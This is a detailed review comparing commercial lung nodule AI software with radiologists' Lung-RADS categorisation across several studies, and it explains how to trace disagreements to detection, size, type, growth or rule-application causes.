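The two products' volumes correlated at 0.95 but differed enough to change Lung-RADS categories. Among nodules of at least 34 mm³ that both products found, the prototype's volumes were larger than Aview's by 25% of the two products' average, or about 9% in diameter. A round solid nodule that Aview measured at 5.6 mm would measure about 6.1 mm with the prototype, which would move a first scan from category 2 to category 3. Above 113 mm³, the difference shrank to 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

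Aview's own volumes were 10% smaller than the radiologists' corrected volumes for nodules of at least 34 mm³, and 21% smaller for those of at least 113 mm³. Trimming a blood vessel off an outline makes a nodule smaller, so the radiologists must also have enlarged many outlines. A 21% difference in volume is about 7% in diameter. A nodule of 8.2 mm in the final reading would measure about 7.6 mm in Aview, which would put it in Lung-RADS category 3 instead of 4A.

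Size was the main cause of wrong scores in categories 3 and 4:

| Cause of the wrong score | Aview | Siemens prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Volume difference | 17 (65%) | 18 (69%) |
| False mark | 5 (19%) | 6 (23%) |
| Wrong nodule type | 3 (12%) | 0 |
| Missed nodule | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |

Kondrashova and colleagues write that in this group Aview's sizes were too low and the prototype's too high. The same 60% would then come from opposite errors, and a hospital that replaced one product with the other could see its recall rate rise or fall without any change in its patients. Their volume figures support the claim about Aview better than the one about the prototype, whose volumes above 113 mm³ didn't differ significantly from the final reading's. In categories 1 and 2, more than 90% of the errors came instead from missed nodules, false marks or the wrong nodule type.

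In the comparison between the two products, unlike in the others, neither set of categories came from the final reading. The two products gave 38% of people different categories, which Kondrashova and colleagues consider too many for a national programme in which centres might buy different software. Using the same software everywhere wouldn't remove the problem, though. In the Korean study by Hwang and colleagues, which they cite, local radiologists and the central radiologist used one system and still chose different categories for 50.6% of people.

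### Routine chest CT in Boston

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* reports much lower agreement between radiologists and a program already in clinical use at Massachusetts General Hospital. The study used 650 consecutive scans from the hospital's own radiology service. Two investigators copied the number, location, type and size of the nodules from each radiologist's report, and the team compared these with the program's output. The report and the output matched completely on 104 scans (16%).

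On 340 scans (52%), the mismatch involved a nodule that the investigators classed as actionable, which they call complete discordance. They attributed 180 of these to detection, meaning the program had missed an actionable nodule or marked a false one, 70 to size, 50 to the lobe and 40 to the nodule's type. On the other 206 mismatched scans (32%), the mismatch involved only less important nodules or features, and size was a factor in 166 of them. The rates didn't differ significantly between men and women or between people under and over 60.

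The radiologists could see the program's output while they wrote, which should have raised agreement. Other parts of the design, however, make the program look worse than a Lung-RADS comparison would.

A complete match required the same nodules with the same sizes in the same places. If the software and the report matched independently on each of four features 63% of the time, they would match on all four only 16% of the time. The investigators did not compare categories, because the program doesn't assign any. In one pictured case, the program measured a ground-glass nodule at 8 mm and the radiologist measured it at 5 mm. That scan counts towards the 84% of scans with a discrepancy, although a ground-glass nodule of either size is category 2.

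The 52% figure depends on the definition of "actionable." The paper's definition is generally category 3 or higher, but the missed nodules shown as examples of complete discordance measure 4 mm and 2 mm. A solid 4 mm nodule is category 3 only if it is new, and a 2 mm one can't be category 3.

The definition's other phrase, "Lung-RADS-defining nodules", may explain the two cases. A 2 mm nodule defines the category of a scan that contains nothing larger. Missing it changes the category from 2 to 1 but doesn't change the follow-up. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the nodules behind the 180 detection failures. If most were this small, the share of scans with a mismatch that could affect follow-up would be closer to 25% (the other 160 scans) than to 52%.

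The expert review doesn't settle whether the program or the radiologists' reports were right. A thoracic radiologist with 21 years' experience looked at the 546 mismatched scans together with the reports and the program's output, and agreed with the report on all but two. Trained readers in van Riel's study disagreed with one another in 29% of comparisons, so an expert who read these scans blind would be very unlikely to agree with the report on 544 of them. The expert most likely started from the report and looked for a reason to overturn it.

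The Boston figures are therefore better evidence that radiologists often didn't follow the program than that the program was wrong.

### First-round scans from the BioMILD trial

The largest recent comparison is *Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening* (2026), in which Ledda, Valsecchi and colleagues used 4,104 first-round scans from BioMILD, an Italian screening trial. They classed each scan as negative (categories 1 and 2) or positive (3 and 4) under Lung-RADS 1.1, once from the trial's original readings and once from the software's categories. The two agreed on 83.5% of scans, with a weighted kappa of 0.47, which is the same as the unweighted kappa when there are only two groups.

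Accounts of the reference reading differ. *Potential for AI as First Reader in Lung Cancer Screening* (2025), a conference poster summary from the International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer, reports that experienced radiologists assigned the categories prospectively. The journal abstract, which is later and more specific, reports that a radiologist classified the original readings retrospectively. If the abstract is right, the reference depends partly on what the original readers wrote down.

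The agreement figure hides how differently the two sides behaved. Ledda and colleagues also checked both readings against lung cancer diagnoses within two years, and from those results one can work back to approximate counts:

| | Software negative | Software positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists negative | 3,011 | 628 | 3,639 |
| Radiologists positive | 50 | 415 | 465 |
| Total | 3,061 | 1,043 | 4,104 |

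These counts give a kappa of 0.47, which matches the published value. The software flagged 25% of the scans and the radiologists flagged 11%. In more than nine in ten disagreements, only the software flagged the scan.

Ledda and colleagues propose using the software as a first reader, so that radiologists read only the scans it flags. They estimate that this would cut the reading workload by 74.7%, the share of scans the software called negative. Radiologists had called about 50 of those scans positive, roughly one in nine of all their positives. Few of these were cancers. Of the 68 people diagnosed with cancer within two years, the software had called six negative and the radiologists seven.

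### The figures side by side

The table combines these results with those of three studies from earlier sections. Each kappa measures agreement between software and radiologists, except in the row that compares two products.

| Study | Scans | Reference | Lung-RADS version | Unit | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondrashova and colleagues, Aview | 946 screening | Reading made with Aview's help | 1.1 | Scan | Exact category | 75%, kappa 0.55 |
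| Same study, Siemens prototype | 946 screening | Same | 1.1 | Scan | Exact category | 55%, kappa 0.33 |
| Same study, product against product | 946 screening | None | 1.1 | Scan | Exact category | 62%, kappa 0.45 |
| Ledda and colleagues | 4,104 screening | Trial readings | 1.1 | Scan | Positive or negative | 83.5%, kappa 0.47 |
| dos Santos and colleagues | 779 screening | Blinded consensus of two | 1.1 | Scan | Positive or negative | 81%, kappa 0.54 |
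| *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* | 650 routine | Reports, checked by an expert | Not compared | Scan | Every nodule's features | 16% |
| *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium* | 117 screening | Radiologists | Not compared | Scan | Any nodule or none | Kappa 0.74 |
| *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, Aview LCS | 374 routine | Reports | Not compared | Nodule | Type | Kappa 0.46 |
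| Same study, Aview LCS | 374 routine | Reports | Not compared | Nodule | Lobe | Kappa 0.95 |

Most of the differences in the last column come from differences in the other columns, so the last column isn't a reliable ranking of the products. The Brazilian software scores 81% when only positive or negative has to match and 47% when the exact category does. Aview's 75% in HANSE is for exact categories, so it can't be compared with the 83.5% from BioMILD.

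Even the two studies that asked the same question can't be ranked. The BioMILD software had higher percent agreement than the Brazilian software but a lower kappa, because the BioMILD radiologists called only 11% of scans positive, compared with 19% in Brazil, and kappa falls when positives are rare. If the BioMILD software had been tested on the Brazilian mix of scans and kept its rates of agreement on positives and negatives, its kappa would have been about 0.58, above the Brazilian software's 0.54.

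*Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* shows how misleading kappa can be within one study. Based on the published totals for the routine scans, Aview LCS and the reports agreed on the nodule's lobe for about 96% of patients and on its type for about 94%. Yet kappa was 0.95 for lobe and 0.46 for type, which suggests that the program was good at locating nodules and poor at classifying them. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and because nearly all the nodules were solid, chance alone would have produced 88% agreement on type. The investigators attribute the low kappa to the shortage of part-solid nodules. They also had a Lung-RADS category from the report and another from Aview LCS for each patient, but they compared both with cancer diagnoses and not with each other.

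The reference matters at least as much. When Kim and colleagues compared radiologists with one another, kappa ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the pair. The only product kappa in the table outside that range is the one for lobes.

Products with the same name may also run different software. HANSE used Coreline's Aview 2.5, while the routine scans were read with Aview LCS 1.1.46, and the results for one release may not hold for the other. Scanner settings differ too. *CT kernels determine AI accuracy in lung cancer screening* summarises work in which a sharper reconstruction kernel, the setting that decides how crisp or smooth the image looks, reduced both the software's sensitivity and its agreement with radiologists on nodule type. A pooled average across these versions and settings would not show how any one product performs on a particular hospital's scans.

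### What the studies have in common

Despite these differences, no product in the table matched a radiologist's exact category on more than 75% of scans, and the one that reached 75% had helped to produce the reference. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* used artificial nodules, for which the right category is known. In that test, manual readings had higher overall match rates than all four products.

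In both studies that sorted scans into positive and negative, the software flagged about twice as many scans as the radiologists did (1,043 against 465 in BioMILD and 272 against 147 in Brazil). This is to be expected of software that marks candidates freely and leaves a person to reject them. The pattern does not hold for every product, since Aview underestimated the volumes of larger nodules in HANSE.

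Agreement also tends to be worst for large nodules, where it matters most. In HANSE, the two products gave different categories to 23% of nodules above 34 mm³ and to 33% of those above 113 mm³. Large nodules are near the limits between categories 3, 4A and 4B, so small differences in size can change their category.

The most common cause of error appears to differ between the studies. In HANSE, it was size for scans in categories 3 and 4. In Boston, it was detection, which caused more than half of the complete discordances. Much of this difference is probably because the Boston team counted very small missed nodules as actionable. HANSE's results for categories 1 and 2, where detection and nodule type caused nearly all the errors, look more like Boston's. Detection errors should therefore be the most common in a hospital's totals, and size errors the most common among scans that lead to early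 follow-up.

### Lung-RADS v2022 and a shared set of scans

None of the studies in the table used Lung-RADS v2022, although software that applies it is in daily use. *The Lithuanian Lung Cancer Screening Model* describes a pilot programme in which Aview LCS Plus groups nodules by v2022 category and a radiologist changes the category where necessary. Such a programme could produce a first comparison under v2022 by saving the software's category before the radiologist edits it. The comparison would probably overstate agreement because the radiologist would have seen the software's category, but every change would identify a scan worth rereading.

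A better test may come from Québec. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,678 first-round screening scans on which a radiologist outlined every nodule and cyst by hand and recorded the features that v2022 uses. The scans also carry the Lung-RADS categories that the programme's radiologists gave at the time. Developers and researchers upload their software to the platform that holds the scans and get back only the results, so nobody can train a program on the test data. Several products could be tested on the same scans against the same reference. Of the studies in the table, only HANSE compared products this way for Lung-RADS categories.

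The set contains no follow-up scans, and 1,539 of its 1,678 scans came from one centre with one model of scanner. Only 12 of its 1,776 nodules are part-solid, so the set provides little evidence about that type, of which Aview missed the largest share in HANSE. The programme began in June 2021, more than a year before Lung-RADS v2022 appeared, so some of the original categories probably follow version 1.1.

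LUCQUE also shows that a program may not be wrong when it disagrees with a radiologist over categories 1 and 2, because radiologists often disagree there themselves. The programme's radiologists put 1,286 scans in category 2 and 164 in categories 3, 4B and 4X, which leaves at most 228 for category 1. The radiologist who outlined the nodules found no nodule or cyst on 872 scans. At least 644 scans (38%) therefore had a category of 2 or higher in one reading and no nodule or cyst in the other. Most of these scans must have had tiny or doubtful nodules that one reader recorded and the other passed over.

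### When the radiologist missed the nodule

Developers respond to low agreement figures by arguing that some mismatches are nodules the software found and the radiologist overlooked. When the radiologist's reading is the reference standard, all of these count as errors by the software.

There is good evidence that radiologists report more suspicious nodules when software helps them. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* gives further results from the Korean randomised trial of health checks, in which 911 people had a scan. Radiologists found a category 3 or 4 nodule in 16.9% of people with Coreline's program and in 10.3% without it. Geppert and colleagues found that the share of findings in categories 3 and 4 also rose with software in three reader studies, from 53% to 66%, from 28.5% to 34.2% and from 50% to 55%. In these studies a person accepted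 each extra nodule, so most of them are probably real.

Other studies scored the radiologists as well as the software, so either could prove more accurate. *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (Walstra, Lancaster and colleagues, 2025) found that the software made significantly fewer negative misclassifications than the radiologists in a European trial. *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study* (Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports less misclassification by software than by human readers on British screening scans. The British study used a 100 mm³ threshold instead of the Lung-RADS limits, so its results don't carry over directly to a category comparison, but they do show that radiologists aren't always more accurate than software.

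Finding more nodules does not necessarily mean finding more cancers. The Korean trial found no cancers, but its participants were too healthy and its median follow-up of about seven months too short to prove much either way. Geppert and colleagues point out that the three reader studies had no reference standard to show whether the additional nodules were malignant.

In BioMILD, only seven of the 68 people with cancer had a scan that the radiologists called negative. So of the roughly 628 scans that only the software flagged, at most seven, or about 1%, belonged to someone diagnosed with cancer within two years. Many of the others may well have contained a real nodule of 6 mm or more that a radiologist had overlooked or measured too small, in which case the software's category would be correct.

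## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

In BioMILD, the software and the radiologists disagreed about roughly 680 of 4,104 scans. A hospital needs to know what caused these disagreements before it can act on them. If most come from missed nodules, only the vendor can do much about them. If most come from image settings that the software handles badly, the hospital can send it a different set of images. If most come from radiologists misreading the category table, the software doesn't need fixing.

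Software reaches a category in steps, and each step uses the result of the one before. The cause of a disagreement is therefore the earliest step at which the software's record and the reader's record differ in a way that changes the category. Finding that step requires both records to include each nodule's position, two axis lengths, volume, type, history (new, stable or growing) and individual category. The software's record should also include the candidates it found and then discarded.

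### Sorting the discordant scans

The sorter starts with the nodule that produced the higher category, looks for it in the other record, and works down the table until the records differ. The examples are invented, and sizes are mean diameters.

| Step | What the records show | Reader | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Only one side has a nodule at that spot | 9.0 mm solid nodule: 4A | Nothing there, 4.0 mm solid nodule elsewhere: 2 |
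| Outline and size | Same nodule and type, sizes on either side of a limit | 7.8 mm solid: 3 | 8.3 mm solid: 4A |
| Nodule type | Same nodule, similar size, different type | 9.0 mm solid: 4A | 9.1 mm calcified: 1 |
| Risk-dominant nodule | Same nodules and sizes, but a different one sets the category | 7.0 and 8.4 mm solid, chose the 7.0: 3 | Same two, chose the 8.4: 4A |
| Comparison with an earlier scan | Same size and type, different history | 5.0 mm solid, there last year: 2 | 5.0 mm solid, new: 3 |
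| Application of the rules | Same size, type and history, different category | 6.0 mm solid, 5.0 mm a year ago: 3 | Same figures: 4A |

Two measurements of a nodule almost never match exactly, so whoever sorts the disagreements needs a way to tell whether a difference changed the category. One way is to replace a single entry in the software's record with the reader's, keep the rest and look up the category again. If using the reader's size changes the category from the software's 4A to the reader's 3, the difference in size was enough to cause the disagreement.

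Sometimes correcting either of two errors would resolve the disagreement. Suppose the software records a solid nodule of 8.3 mm (category 4A), and the reader records the same nodule as part-solid, 7.6 mm with a 5 mm core (category 3). Correcting only the size gives a solid nodule of 7.6 mm, and correcting only the type gives a part-solid nodule of 8.3 mm with a 5 mm core. Both are category 3. Size comes earlier in the table, so the scan counts as a size disagreement, but the sorter should also note the type error. Otherwise the tally will overstate the reliability of the later steps.

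It also helps to first recompute each category from its own record, which takes seconds and finds mistakes like those van Riel's readers made in applying the rules.

The person sorting the disagreements should be a radiologist who didn't produce the reference reading, and should see the two records labelled A and B. This is to avoid favouring the radiologist's report, as the expert in the Boston study probably did.

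Software may leave out a nodule because it failed to detect it or because a size limit excluded it. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) compared Aview LCS with the consensus of two radiologists on 300 first screening scans from Tianjin, China. On one scan, the program left a solid lesion of 39,810 mm³ unmarked because it ignores anything above 30,000 mm³, the volume of a ball about 39 mm across. The developers chose this size limit to reduce false marks and because they treated larger lesions as masses, not nodules. On another scan, the program missed a 90 mm³ nodule attached to the lining of the lung. Both would look like misses in a spreadsheet of categories, but changing the size limit would fix only the first.

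Software that assigns categories treats the nodule with the highest category as risk-dominant, so the choice itself is rarely the error. When the software and the reader choose different nodules, the sorter should check why the software ranked its nodule highest. It may have mistaken a vessel for a nodule or overestimated a nodule's size. Mao and colleagues defined the risk-dominant nodule as the one with the largest solid part. On the images that suited it best, the software found 97 of the 111 nodules that the radiologists had chosen (87%), but in 40 of those 97 cases it ranked another nodule as larger. The software and the radiologists would therefore have based follow-up on the same nodule in only 57 of the 111 scans.

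With human readers, the choice can be a cause of its own, as it was in most of the disagreements among van Riel's readers.

### Size differences near a limit

A solid nodule of 100 mm³ on a first scan is category 2, and one of 120 mm³ is category 3. If both are spherical, their diameters are 5.8 mm and 6.1 mm. This difference of less than 0.4 mm is too small to see by eye, but it changes the follow-up interval from twelve months to six.

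Repeat scans of the same nodule can differ by nearly as much. Bartlett, Kemp and colleagues (2021), in *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry*, scanned people at a London hospital twice, 2 to 13 minutes apart. Each person got off the table between scans, and one radiologist measured the nodules on both scans with the same software. For 100 solid nodules with an average volume of 81 mm³, the limits of agreement between the two scans were −16.4% and 14.6%. The nodules had not changed, so the whole difference came from factors such as breathing, position and where the software drew the edge. With that much variation, a solid nodule between about 98 and 130 mm³ could fall in category 2 on one scan and category 3 on the next.

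Diameters measured by hand vary more than those calculated from software volume measurements. In *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, which explains the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's recommendations, Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single diameter measured with on-screen calipers is accurate to within about ±1.1 mm. For a 100 mm³ nodule, they estimate that a diameter calculated from a good volume measurement is accurate to within ±0.2 mm. So if a radiologist measures 6.5 mm by hand and the software's volume corresponds to 5.8 mm, the mismatch is not evidence against the software, and the radiologist's figure is less certain.

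This suggests dividing the size disagreements into two groups before looking at any images. Where the sizes differ by no more than the measurement error, the sorter can record "borderline", since neither side made an identifiable mistake. Where they differ by more, the outline is worth checking. The usual causes are an outline that includes a vessel or a piece of the chest wall, or one that leaves out part of the nodule. Prokop and colleagues treat a volume as unusable if it seems to be off by more than 20%, and they expect such errors mostly with nodules attached to other structures, cystic nodules and the cores of part-solid nodules.

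The direction of the differences in borderline cases can also help identify their cause. If the software measured 30 of 60 nodules larger and the other 30 smaller, the differences are probably noise, and no adjustment will remove them. If it measured 50 of 60 larger, the two sides are measuring differently, perhaps because one includes the blurred edge of the nodule, and a fixed correction might help.

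### Reconstruction kernel, slice thickness and nodule type

Radiology departments often turn the same raw data into two sets of images, one with a soft reconstruction kernel, which suppresses noise, and one with a sharp kernel, which brings out edges. Some software analyzes whichever set the hospital sends it.

Mao and colleagues tested how much that matters by running Aview on four versions of each of their 300 scans. The radiologists had found a solid or part-solid nodule of at least 30 mm³ on 111 scans. The table shows how often the software also detected such a nodule, its kappa with the radiologists on whether one was present, and how often it classified the nodule's type correctly. The last column covers only cases where the software's largest nodule was also the radiologists' choice.

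| Images | Scans with a nodule that the software flagged | Kappa | Right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft kernel, 1 mm slices | 77.5% | 0.65 | 50 of 57 (88%) |
| Medium-soft kernel, 2 mm slices | 74.8% | 0.60 | 43 of 55 (78%) |
| Soft kernel, 2 mm slices | 74.8% | 0.60 | 32 of 53 (60%) |
| Sharp kernel, 1 mm slices | 31.5% | 0.25 | 11 of 62 (18%) |

With the sharp kernel, the software missed the nodule on 76 of the 111 scans. On 58 of those 76, it had marked the nodule but then labelled it calcified. Calcification usually means an old, healed infection, so the software excluded the nodule. Sharp kernels exaggerate the density at edges, and in a small nodule that can look like calcium. The kernel had little effect on detection, since the software found the radiologists' nodule on 91 scans with the sharp kernel and 97 with the medium-soft one.

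These are type errors that look like misses, and they are the reason to ask the vendor for discarded candidates. They also cause large category changes. A 9 mm solid nodule falls from 4A to 1 if the software classifies it as fully calcified. With the soft kernel, the common error was labeling solid nodules as ground-glass (16 of 53), which would move the same nodule from 4A to 2.

Slice thickness mattered much less. Increasing it from 1 mm to 2 mm with the same kernel did not significantly change any of the results. However, the 2 mm images were resampled from the 1 mm ones, and nobody tested slices of 3 mm or more, which some hospitals still keep in their archives.

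Mao and colleagues recommend giving the software the same kernel that the radiologists use. The software did best on medium-soft images, but the radiologists judged nodule type only on those images. The study therefore can't fully determine whether the software works best on them or did best partly because the reference came from them. This uncertainty hardly matters for the sharp kernel, because it is implausible that 46 of 62 nodules were really calcified and two radiologists overlooked it. The study tested one release of one program, with co-authors from the company that makes it, and other programs may react differently.

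A hospital can check its own installation with 50 scans by running each scan through the software once for every set of images the scanner produces and comparing the categories. If the categories differ between sets, the protocol should record the reconstruction kernel beside the software release number.

### Four products on the same phantom

The cause of a disagreement is easier to trace on a phantom, where the correct answer is known and any departure from it is an error. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* describes a large test of this kind in Chongqing, China. The investigators placed artificial nodules in a model chest in 60 arrangements, using 169 nodules in all (71 solid, 59 ground-glass and 39 part-solid). They scanned each arrangement at a standard, a low and an ultra-low dose (2.8, 0.9 and 0.07 millisieverts) and reconstructed each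 scan with two kernels and three algorithms, producing 1,080 sets of images.

Three products, InferRead CT Lung, uAI-ChestCare and LungDoc, did everything automatically, including assigning the Lung-RADS v2022 category. For the fourth, Siemens's Lung CAD, two radiology interns used the program's measurements to look up the category. Four radiologists with two to 20 years' experience read all the images twice, once as ordinary CT slices and once as volume renderings, three-dimensional views whose colour and opacity depend on density.

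The table gives the share of nodules placed in the right category.

| Reader | 2 | 3 | 4A | 4B | All | Nodules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung | 51% | 75% | 47% | 73% | 55% | 93% |
| Lung CAD, with interns | 73% | 85% | 94% | 47% | 81% | 68% |
| uAI-ChestCare | 66% | 42% | 58% | 34% | 57% | 92% |
| LungDoc | 85% | 45% | 66% | 42% | 69% | 95% |
| Radiologists, ordinary CT | 86% | 83% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 72% |
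| Radiologists, volume rendering | 85% | 86% | 81% | 78% | 83% | 92% |

The radiologists were better than the automatic products at assigning categories, but the match rates must leave out the nodules that a reader missed. On ordinary CT, the radiologists matched 86% of categories while finding only 72% of the nodules. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough share of all nodules that each reader both found and categorised correctly: 62% for the radiologists on ordinary CT, 66% for LungDoc, 55% for Lung CAD and just over 50% for the other two products. With volume rendering, the radiologists reached 77%. Many of the nodules they missed on ordinary CT were tiny and would have been category 2 anyway, so the software's advantage in detection matters less than these figures suggest.

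The weak categories follow from the type errors. The article reports, for each automatic product, a percentage of each nodule type that it "correctly identified", but these must be error rates. Otherwise LungDoc would have recognised 0.16% of solid nodules while putting 66% of the 4A nodules, which were largely solid, in the right category. Read as errors, the figures fit the table well:

- InferRead got the type wrong for 35% of solid nodules and 42% of ground-glass ones, but for only 1% of part-solid ones. The investigators saw solid nodules labelled as calcified, which lowers the category, and image noise turning ground-glass nodules into part-solid ones, which raises it. This explains the product's poor results in 4A and 2.
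- LungDoc got almost every solid nodule right and 42% of the part-solid ones wrong. It classed most of the more suspicious part-solid nodules as ground-glass, which would put them in category 2.
- uAI-ChestCare made few type errors on part-solid nodules (3%), but it put most of the high-grade ones in 4X. The nodules were smooth balls without any of the extra features that 4X requires. Since 4X and 4B lead to the same next steps, this error would matter less to a patient than the 34% in the table implies.

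Lung CAD's results in 4B have another cause. The investigators attribute all of its mismatches to measurement. The largest solid nodule was 12 mm across, so under the Lung-RADS limits only part-solid nodules with the 9 mm core could be 4B. If the software measures that core slightly more than 1 mm too small, the nodule becomes a 4A.

The products differed in how accurately they measured nodule size. The average error in volume was 10% for uAI-ChestCare and 14% for Lung CAD, about the same as the radiologists' 15%, but 29% for LungDoc and 33% for InferRead. A 33% error in volume is an error of about 10% in diameter, enough for a 7.5 mm nodule to be measured as 8.2 mm.

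Lowering the dose affected detection more than categorization. Between the standard and the ultra-low dose, the share of ground-glass nodules that InferRead found fell from 93% to 65%, and the other two automatic products lost about 20 percentage points or more. The share of found nodules that the products put in the right category changed much less. It fell from 61% to 52% for uAI-ChestCare and barely moved for LungDoc. For radiologists on ordinary CT, it fell from 91% to 80%. At the intermediate dose, the closest to screening practice, all three products found at least 95% of the nodules.

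The sharp kernel mainly added false marks. InferRead's specificity was 0.90 with the soft kernel and 0.66 with the sharp one, and uAI-ChestCare's fell from 0.99 to 0.82. Results for the other two products changed little. The investigators found no combination of dose and settings that suited every product, so a hospital has good reason to test a program on its own images.

Smooth, round nodules are the easiest to measure, and the phantom had no scars, infections or earlier scans, so these results probably overstate the performance of both the products and the radiologists.

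### The growth rule

The American College of Radiology sets the Lung-RADS growth limit at 1.5 mm in mean diameter within 12 months and adds a volume in brackets, more than 2 mm³. These two limits are very different, since a round nodule that grows from 6.0 to 7.6 mm gains about 117 mm³. A programmer could reasonably take them as equivalent because the other volume limits in Lung-RADS match the diameters beside them.

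| Diameter at the earlier scan | Volume gained if the diameter rises by 1.5 mm | Rise in diameter if the volume gains 2 mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 54 mm³ | 0.08 mm |
| 6 mm | 108 mm³ | 0.04 mm |
| 8 mm | 181 mm³ | 0.02 mm |
| 12 mm | 383 mm³ | 0.01 mm |

The 2 mm³ figure probably comes from a conversion table. Slides that the ACR (2019) issued with version 1.1 list diameters beside sphere volumes, starting with 1.5 mm and 2 mm³. That conversion works for a size limit but not for a change in size, because the volume added by a 1.5 mm increase in diameter depends on how large the nodule already was. In the same slides, the ACR refers people who measure volume to a separate online calculator to determine whether a change is real, so it evidently didn't intend 2 mm³ for that purpose in 2019.

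Software that applied the 2 mm³ threshold literally would report growth in many nodules that had not changed. In Bartlett's study, the measured volumes of unchanged nodules differed between two scans taken minutes apart, with a standard deviation of about 6.7 mm³. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 45% of the nodules appeared to gain more than 2 mm³. The share would approach one half for larger nodules, because their repeat measurements typically differ by tens of cubic millimetres.

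The literal rule would have a severe effect on categories. A growing solid nodule is a 4A if it is under 8 mm and a 4B if it is 8 mm or more. If a woman's 9 mm solid nodule is unchanged after three months, she moves down to category 3 and returns in six months. Under the literal rule, she would have nearly an even chance of a 4B and a referral, perhaps for a biopsy. Someone with five small, stable nodules would almost certainly have at least one that the software counted as growing.

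This error is easy to find in a validation. The person sorting the disagreements lists every nodule that the software labelled as growing and looks for those whose diameter increased by 1.5 mm or less. The vendor should also be able to say which growth threshold the program uses.

There is little warning of this in the published literature. *RADS ALPHABET*, a review for young and general radiologists, repeats both figures as alternatives. So do McCusker, Ellis and colleagues (2026) in *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol of the Australian National Lung Cancer Screening Program*, although they then replace the rule for other reasons. Critics have instead questioned the 1.5 mm threshold. *Pulmonary nodules measurements in CT lung cancer screening* cites a comparison in which two readers' mean diameters for the same nodule could differ by about 1.9 mm if it was smooth and 2.0 mm if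 it was lobulated. A radiologist using calipers can therefore record growth, or miss it, through measurement error alone, so a disagreement with the software about growth may well come from the reference reading.

The alternatives use volume doubling time:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 / ln(later volume / earlier volume)

The Australian programme counts a nodule as growing if its volume has risen by more than 25% and its doubling time is under 600 days. Prokop and colleagues require a doubling time under 250 days at a three-month scan, 400 at six months and 500 at twelve months or later before sending anyone for tests. They require faster growth over short intervals because a small measurement error then has a large effect on the calculated rate.

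Researchers disagree about the 25% growth threshold. Bartlett and colleagues argue that 15% may already be real growth in small nodules, because their measurements from repeat scans rarely differed by more than that. McCusker and colleagues reject the lower threshold for a national programme because Bartlett's team used one scanner and one software program, while people in Australia will be scanned at different sites with different equipment. That objection applies to most hospitals too.

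The rule application example in the sorting table shows how much the result depends on the definition, even when the measurements are the same. A solid nodule measures 5.0 mm on one yearly scan and 6.0 mm on the next. The 1.0 mm increase is too small to count as growth under Lung-RADS. But the American College of Radiology also says that a nodule that crosses a size limit takes the category of its new size, whether or not it has grown, so this one moves to category 3. A program that skipped this note would leave it in category 2, and one that used 2 mm³ as its growth threshold would put it in 4A. The nodule's doubling time is about 463 days, so it counts as growing under both the Australian and the European definitions.

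Other disagreements over an earlier scan have simpler causes. The software may have received no earlier scan, or matched the nodule to a different one nearby. Different programs may have measured the two sizes. Prokop and colleagues recommend remeasuring the old scan with the new software after a change of product or a major update. If nobody recorded a nodule last time, a radiologist who finds it on the old images will classify it as existing, while software that relies on the previous list of nodules will classify it as new.

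Even a correct finding of "stable" may do little to rule out cancer after a short interval. McCusker and colleagues cite a series of 76 cancers found by screening, of which only 7% had grown measurably after three months.

### Rules that need judgement

A program can look up size, type and growth in a table, but several parts of Lung-RADS v2022 require more than that. Disagreements over those parts will appear at the last step of the sort, where both sides have recorded the same nodule at the same size.

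| Rule | What the reader has to judge | Likely result from software that uses only size, type and growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4X | Whether a category 3 or 4 nodule has spikes, enlarged lymph nodes nearby or other suspicious features | Stays in 3, 4A or 4B |
| Nodules against the lung lining | Whether a solid nodule under 10 mm is smooth and oval, lens-shaped or triangular | 3 or 4A instead of 2 |
| Cysts | Whether the lesion is a cyst or a hollow nodule, and whether its wall is thick or divided | No mark, or a category based on its diameter |
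| Airway nodules | Which branch it is in, and whether it is mucus | No mark, or a category based on its diameter |
| Suspected infection | Whether new findings look like infection | 3, 4A or 4B instead of 0 |
| Slow growth | Whether a solid or part-solid nodule has crept up over several scans | 2 or 3 instead of 4B |

Category 4X is the hardest to validate because radiologists disagree about it so much. In *Effectiveness of radiologist training in improving reader agreement for Lung-RADS 4X categorization*, the expert panel put 48 of the 112 category 4 nodules (43%) in 4X. Nineteen radiologists judged half of the nodules before training and the other half afterwards. They put more nodules in 4X than the panel did before training and fewer afterwards, and their average kappa with the panel rose only from 0.39 to 0.47. The gain came from the inexperienced readers, who did about as well as the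 experienced ones after training. Kappa also varied less between readers after training, with the standard deviation falling from 0.16 to 0.09.

If trained radiologists reach only 0.47 agreement with a panel, a program's failure to assign 4X to a particular nodule is weak evidence against it. Some products, such as ClariPulmo, avoid the problem by not using the category. For a fair comparison, readers in a validation can record two categories for nodules with suspicious features, one based only on size, type and growth and one that adds those features. The software's result can then be compared with the first, which is the category it was designed to produce. The study should still report how many nodules the readers upgraded, because the software would miss these changes, and upgrading a nodule from category 3 to 4X replaces a six-month wait with an immediate referral.

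Shape affects the category of a solid nodule on the lung's lining. The ACR slides estimate that nodules on the fissures between the lobes, which are usually small lymph nodes, make up about 20% of those found in screening, and cite a pooled analysis with no cancers among 571. Version 1.1 applied a more lenient rule only to nodules on the fissures, because the college then thought there was too little evidence for those along the ribs. Version 2022 applies the rule to both, so a program built for version 1.1 will rate nodules along the ribs too high.

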